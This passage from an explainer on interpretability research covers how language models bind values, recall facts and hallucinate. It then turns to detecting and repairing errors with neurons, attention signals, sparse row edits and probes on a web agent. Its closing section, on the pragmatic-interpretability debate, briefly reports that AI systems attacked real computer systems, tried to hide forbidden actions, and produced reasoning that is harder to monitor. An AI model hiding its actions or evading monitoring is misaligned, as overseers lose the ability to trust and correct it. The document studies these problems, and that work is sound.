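nats of information about the right value, where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. In the easiest case in the table, the right value outscored the other candidates on 25.5% of all prompts, which gives 0.45 nats. The probe's accuracy of 73.9% gives 2.32, though Karim and colleagues treat this as a rough guide because it covers only errors. The comparison has another weakness. The 0.45 is a minimum, and a small minimum doesn't prove that the model used little information.

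They also patched activations between pairs of prompts that had the same keys and values but different filler. One prompt had random filler, and the other repeated the competing value and led to a binding error. The next table shows how much of the lost margin between the right value and its competitor returned when they copied one activation from the random-filler run into the failing run:

| Model | Strongest late attention layer | Last MLP layer |
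|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the right value and late MLP layers corrupt it. The claim about attention fits all three models, but the claim about MLPs fits only two, and the results for those two have another possible explanation. A negative score means that the MLP output from the random-filler run favoured the right value less than the output it replaced. The last MLP layer was therefore more helpful, or less harmful, in the failing run than in the random-filler run. It may suppress whichever value is ahead, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do.

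Individual heads in Gemma had opposite effects on the second task. Removing head 25.2 raised the correct value's margin by 0.51, while removing head 22.3 lowered it by 0.32, so head 22.3 seems to counteract the bias toward recent values.

Restating the right value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler, so the model could do the task when the value was closer. Restating the value did not help Llama on the second task with 2,048 tokens. Karim and colleagues attribute this to gating, but the right value still trailed another candidate by 1.35 on average, so binding had failed as well. These results come mainly from synthetic prompts, and the researchers leave open whether the same failures occur when models answer questions about real documents.

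### Diagnosing one false answer

Suppose a model completes "Toulouse is the twin city of" with " Paris" when the correct answer is " Atlanta". Whether it should have declined to answer depends on the known-entity features. The measurements below have invented results and concern only why the model produced " Paris".

The first check is to ask the model which American city is twinned with Toulouse. It outputs " Atlanta", so the fact is in the weights. The lower MLP layers at " Toulouse" add 1.8 to the logit of " Atlanta", close to the average of 2.0 for similar questions that the model answers correctly. The three-run patching test gives an average effect of 0.2 for early components and 0.6 for late ones. These results point to a late-site error. If the MLP contribution had been 0.1 and the early effects larger, the error would more likely be in retrieval.

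Next, the analyst replaces "twin city" with "something". " Paris" remains the top prediction with nearly the same logit. In the original prompt, the late heads put only 4% of their attention on "twin", compared with 25% on the questions the model gets right. The relation has little influence on the answer, as one would expect from overshadowing. Counting how often the training data connect Toulouse with each city would test that explanation further.

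The analyst then puts "Toulouse is twinned with Atlanta" before the prompt, and the model still answers " Paris". A copying head puts 60% of its attention on " Atlanta", so the model has found the right place in the text. Setting the late MLP layers to their average outputs changes the answer to " Atlanta", which suggests that stored knowledge outweighed the text. If the head had put only 2% of its attention on " Atlanta", the failure would have been in reading the text.

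Among the names of cities, the gate gap on this longer prompt is 2 and the value gap is −1, so the model made a binding error. A probe trained on many similar prompts recovers " Atlanta" from the final vector. The same answer now fits four descriptions, and each signature can have other causes:

| Suspected failure | Signature | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact not retrieved | Lower MLP layers add little to " Atlanta" | Recall through attention, or a direction that the unembedding can't read in early layers |
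| Fact retrieved but not selected | Late components have the larger patching effects | A common association, or both steps failing |
| Common association dominates | " Paris" survives the loss of "twin city" | No retrieval of " Atlanta", which leaves " Paris" without a rival |
| Memory outweighs the text | Heads attend to " Atlanta", but the answer changes only when MLP layers are averaged | A head that attends correctly but writes too little, or general damage from averaging |
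| Answer encoded but not used | A probe finds " Atlanta" in the final vector | Any late failure that leaves a trace of the right answer |

The overlaps make the order of the tests important. If the model never retrieved " Atlanta", the late heads would have nothing to extract, and the model would still answer " Paris" after the change of wording. An analyst who started with the late layers could therefore mistake an early failure for a late one. The longer prompt can separate these cases because it supplies " Atlanta", so the model doesn't have to recall it. If the model then answers correctly, its late layers can select the city when it is available, and retrieval is the more likely fault. If it still answers " Paris", as in this example, restoring the missing fact in the lower layers would probably not be enough.

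## Using circuit knowledge to detect and repair errors

The tests on the Toulouse question traced the fault to the late layers, but they explain only one wrong answer. To be useful, knowledge of a fault has to apply to questions that nobody has analysed, and a repair must not change right answers. Circuit-based methods should also work better than simpler ones that don't require locating the fault, such as a linear probe on the residual stream.

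### A few neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons whose activity separates right answers from wrong ones. The group, at Tsinghua University, sampled several answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. At the tokens of each answer, they measured how large each neuron's output was compared with the output of its whole layer:

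$$\frac{\lVert a_i v_i \rVert}{\lVert \sum_j a_j v_j \rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $v_i$ is the vector it writes. They then trained a linear classifier on these ratios with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so pushes most weights to zero. Neurons with positive weights count as evidence of a wrong answer and are called H-Neurons (hallucination-associated neurons).

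There are very few of them. Mistral-7B has about 459,000 neurons, of which the classifier used about 160. In Llama-3.1-8B, it used about nine. The table shows how often the classifier was right, with the result for equally many random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Neurons used per 100,000 | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
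| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifier was trained only on TriviaQA questions, so the last two columns test whether the signal transfers. It transfers to biomedical questions with a loss of 3 to 12 percentage points. On questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", it works well in most of the models but fails in Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons do better. Random neurons are also a weak baseline, and a probe on the whole residual vector would be a harder test of whether selecting these neurons helps.

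To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise, relied on a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, or followed a harmful instruction. Larger factors generally made the models comply more often, though not in every model at every strength. They conclude that the neurons reflect over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when the response is false or unsafe, and don't simply encode false facts.

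None of these four tests measures false recall, so they don't show that suppressing the neurons would stop a model from naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Suppression could even cause errors when memory and context conflict. In the test with misleading passages, following the passage counts as a failure, but a model that summarises a report should follow the report.

### A signal spread over many heads

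Attention patterns also predict errors. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention is from an even split over the $T$ tokens it can see:

$$D = \ln T - H(A), \qquad H(A) = -\sum_j A_j \ln A_j$$

With four tokens, $D$ is 0 when attention is split evenly, 0.45 when the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.39 when all attention goes to one token. Averaging $D$ over the tokens of the answer gives one number per head. A linear classifier with an L1 penalty uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right.

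The usual score for such a classifier is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions), about 0.84 on TriviaQA, and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K (a set of school-level word problems). These scores come from cross-validation within each dataset, so they don't measure transfer to other kinds of question.

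For Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary probe on the hidden states scored 0.850 on TriviaQA, slightly above the 0.835 for attention divergence. On TruthfulQA, attention divergence scored 0.906 and the probe 0.823. But the probe's figures come from a different paper, and the TruthfulQA sample was small. *ReDeEP*'s method, which is based on a specific account of how copying heads and MLP layers compete, scored only 0.49 on multi-step questions in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.78 for attention divergence. *ReDeEP* was designed for answers drawn from a supplied text, so this comparison may be unfair.

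The signal does not depend on a few heads, evidently because other heads carry much the same information. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest weights from the classifier's inputs and retrained it, the score on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. Removing all the middle layers lowered the score only to 0.844.

This is a reason for caution about the H-Neurons too. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, an L1 penalty lets the classifier drop one of them without losing accuracy. A short list therefore shows that a few neurons are enough to predict errors, but thousands of others might predict them equally well. Repeating the search without the H-Neurons would show whether the signal is concentrated in them.

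### Repairing a sparse set of rows

Detecting an error only requires a signal that correlates with it, but repairing it requires changing something that affects the answer. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines an error circuit as a small set of MLP components whose removal corrects wrong answers and leaves right ones intact. The circuits in earlier sections instead had to reproduce a behaviour.

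The models they repaired, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, have gated MLP layers:

$$W_{\text{down}}\,\big(g(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The components are single rows of these three matrices, about a million in each model. The search and repair take five steps:

1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong and questions that it gets right. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrects each wrong answer with as few changes as possible.
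2. Give every row a switch, and train the switches to make the corrected answers more likely when some rows are off, while keeping the right answers likely. The weights don't change.
3. Let the model write four answers to each question with the chosen rows off. Score each answer, and adjust the switches to favour answers that score above the average of the four.
4. Switch rows back on if the repair works without removing them.
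5. Switch all the rows on again and train only the selected ones on the corrected answers.

The third step is there because a model that writes freely may make different mistakes from those in the corrected examples. Answer $k$, with score $r_k$, has weight $(r_k - \bar{r})/s$ in the update, where $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four scores. Scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

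For a mixed set of errors on GSM8K, the method selected about 1.4 to 1.5% of the rows, or roughly 15,000. The table compares it with LoRA and with a version that skips steps 3 and 4. "Other tasks" is the average over eight unrelated benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, other tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80% | 66.6% | 73% | 62.4% |
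| LoRA | 88% | 66.8% | 50% | 56.6% |
| Without steps 3 and 4 | 87% | 65.0% | 73% | 60.0% |
| RESCUE | 91% | 66.6% | 77% | 61.3% |

The repair did not use the benchmark questions, so these gains are on new problems. It did little damage to Qwen but modestly reduced Llama's performance, mostly on multi-step arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 73% to 68%.

It is less clear that the gains come from repairing faulty arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues repaired Qwen on medical questions instead, its GSM8K score rose to 86%, and LoRA training on the same medical questions raised it to 85%. More than half of the 11-point gain therefore appeared without training on maths errors. Both repairs trained the model on concise reasoning with a clearly marked final answer, which might account for some of the gain.

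The medical repair fixed most of the known errors but hardly improved accuracy on other medical questions. Accuracy on the repair set, which includes the questions used for training, rose from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 81% in Llama. On the public test, MedMCQA, Qwen rose from 59% to 60% and Llama stayed at 59%.

Rewording the questions can also reduce the gain in accuracy. The researchers found separate circuits for ten recurring types of maths error, five in Llama and five in Qwen. Switching off a circuit raised accuracy on its own set of questions to between 76% and 95%. When they reworded the questions and switched off the same rows, accuracy rose by an average of 46 percentage points in Llama but only 15 in Qwen. For one type of error in Qwen, switching off the circuit raised accuracy from 1% to 91% on the original wording, but only from 17% to 25% on the new wording. Much of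 what the search finds in Qwen therefore seems to depend on the phrasing.

To test whether the choice of rows matters, Liu and colleagues started the search from ten random sets of the same size for each of four error types. Switching these rows off gave average accuracies of 0 to 13.5%, compared with 90 to 95% for the original circuits. This shows that location matters when rows are switched off, but they didn't train the random rows, so it doesn't show whether location matters for training. ROME could rewrite a fact in layers where causal tracing found little sign of it, so training rows outside the circuit might also repair errors.

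The rows RESCUE selects also don't show what the model was computing when it made the error, even though intervening on them is effective. A row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $W_{\text{up}}$ belongs to a neuron, but a row of $W_{\text{down}}$ determines one entry of the vector the layer writes to the residual stream, and single entries of the residual stream have no meaning of their own.

### Agents that invent web-page elements

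An agent uses a language model to choose a series of actions, each of which changes the model's next input. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At every step, the model received a list of available actions and had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

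The researchers first tried the approach suggested by *ReDeEP*, strengthening attention heads and weakening MLP layers. They found ten heads that supported valid choices by adding noise to each head in turn, and three MLP layers that produced invalid choices when amplified. Tripling the heads' outputs and halving those of the MLP layers fixed 4.4% of the invented actions and broke 3.5% of the valid ones. Because valid actions were about twice as common, this would make the agent slightly worse overall. The last column of the table applies each pair of rates to 1,000 actions with the same mix:

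| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Invented actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 326 |
| Ten heads; MLP layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 335 |
| All heads in layer 22; MLP layers 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27; MLP layers 22 to 24 | 5.9% | 27.6% | 493 |
| Steering with a linear probe | 85% | 7% | 96 |

The second intervention was the best of several dozen combinations, so its result is probably somewhat flattering.

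The failure occurred partly because no single component produced this kind of error. When the model invents an action, it usually writes something plausible, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". By contrast, amplifying one MLP layer tenfold produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000". The components that affect the output when amplified this much may not be the ones that cause the ordinary error.

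Activation patching had a similar problem with the input. When the model had invented an action beginning with "Search", adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of that word far more than adding noise to the task description did. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 brought back 0.36 of the probability, but restoring any one attention or MLP layer brought back less than 0.08. The list therefore matters, but it is long, and the result doesn't show which of its properties misled the model. For about half of the valid actions, the agent had used the same element in an earlier step and could copy it from its history, so corrupting the list often changed nothing.

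Matched pairs of prompts, like those for the indirect-object task, were also hard to make. Aghzal and colleagues tried deleting the action that the model had correctly chosen, but the model then invented an action in only 38% of cases. Even when the first step was comparable, the two runs soon led to different pages, and at the next step the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time.

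A linear probe did much better. Trained on the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, it predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80. To steer the model, the researchers used a probe trained at the point where the model starts to name the element. If $w$ holds the probe's weights and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each entry of the stream, the steering direction is

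$$\hat{v} = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

The division is entry by entry, and the minus sign makes the vector point towards valid actions. The last row of the table gives the results of adding a multiple of $\hat{v}$ to the stream.

However, both the probe's predictions and its steering became much worse when the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list. The probe's direction had captured something about the format as well as the error. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not help, because those that differed most between valid and invented actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

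An invented action is by definition not on the list, so ordinary code can catch every one even more simply, by comparing the model's choice with the list. Catching this error therefore doesn't require interpretability methods, but the case is useful for testing them.

### Understanding or measurable progress

Results like these bear on a dispute about what interpretability research should aim for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now try to solve problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence goes well, choosing those where their skills give them an advantage. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and give a clear result. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic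 Interpretability*, Nanda stresses that these tasks should address safety problems in today's models. The team had previously published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

Its rule is to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail. Following this rule for the web agent would have led straight to the linear probe or the comparison with the list.

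Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Jack Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. He says it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

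Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less than it used to. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions. The team is still looking for the causes of errors, but it starts from incidents that have already happened instead of trying to map the whole model first.

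*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's position, argues that understanding a model and improving its score don't combine well as aims. It points out that interpretability research takes extra work but has to compete with methods that ignore the model's internals. Researchers then end up keeping whatever scored well, whether or not it led to any understanding. Its example is a class of tools that describe a model's activations in words. These tools can describe thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. The critique concludes that researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

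The web-agent probe illustrates this objection. It had by far the best score of any intervention on the model, but nothing in the score indicated that a numbered list would disable it. Knowing what the probe had detected might have revealed this weakness. But the attempt to find the responsible heads and layers didn't explain what it had detected either, and only a measured result showed that the intervention did more harm than good.

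A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the demand for a clear path to usefulness, arguing that the most important discoveries almost never come with one. The commenter's examples are Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes DeepMind's approach, accepts that research driven by curiosity can be very effective, but recommends setting a time limit and then checking the findings on a proxy task. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long to wait before testing. An early test would seem misleading to someone who expects understanding to take decades, but necessary to someone who expects dangerous failures within a few years.
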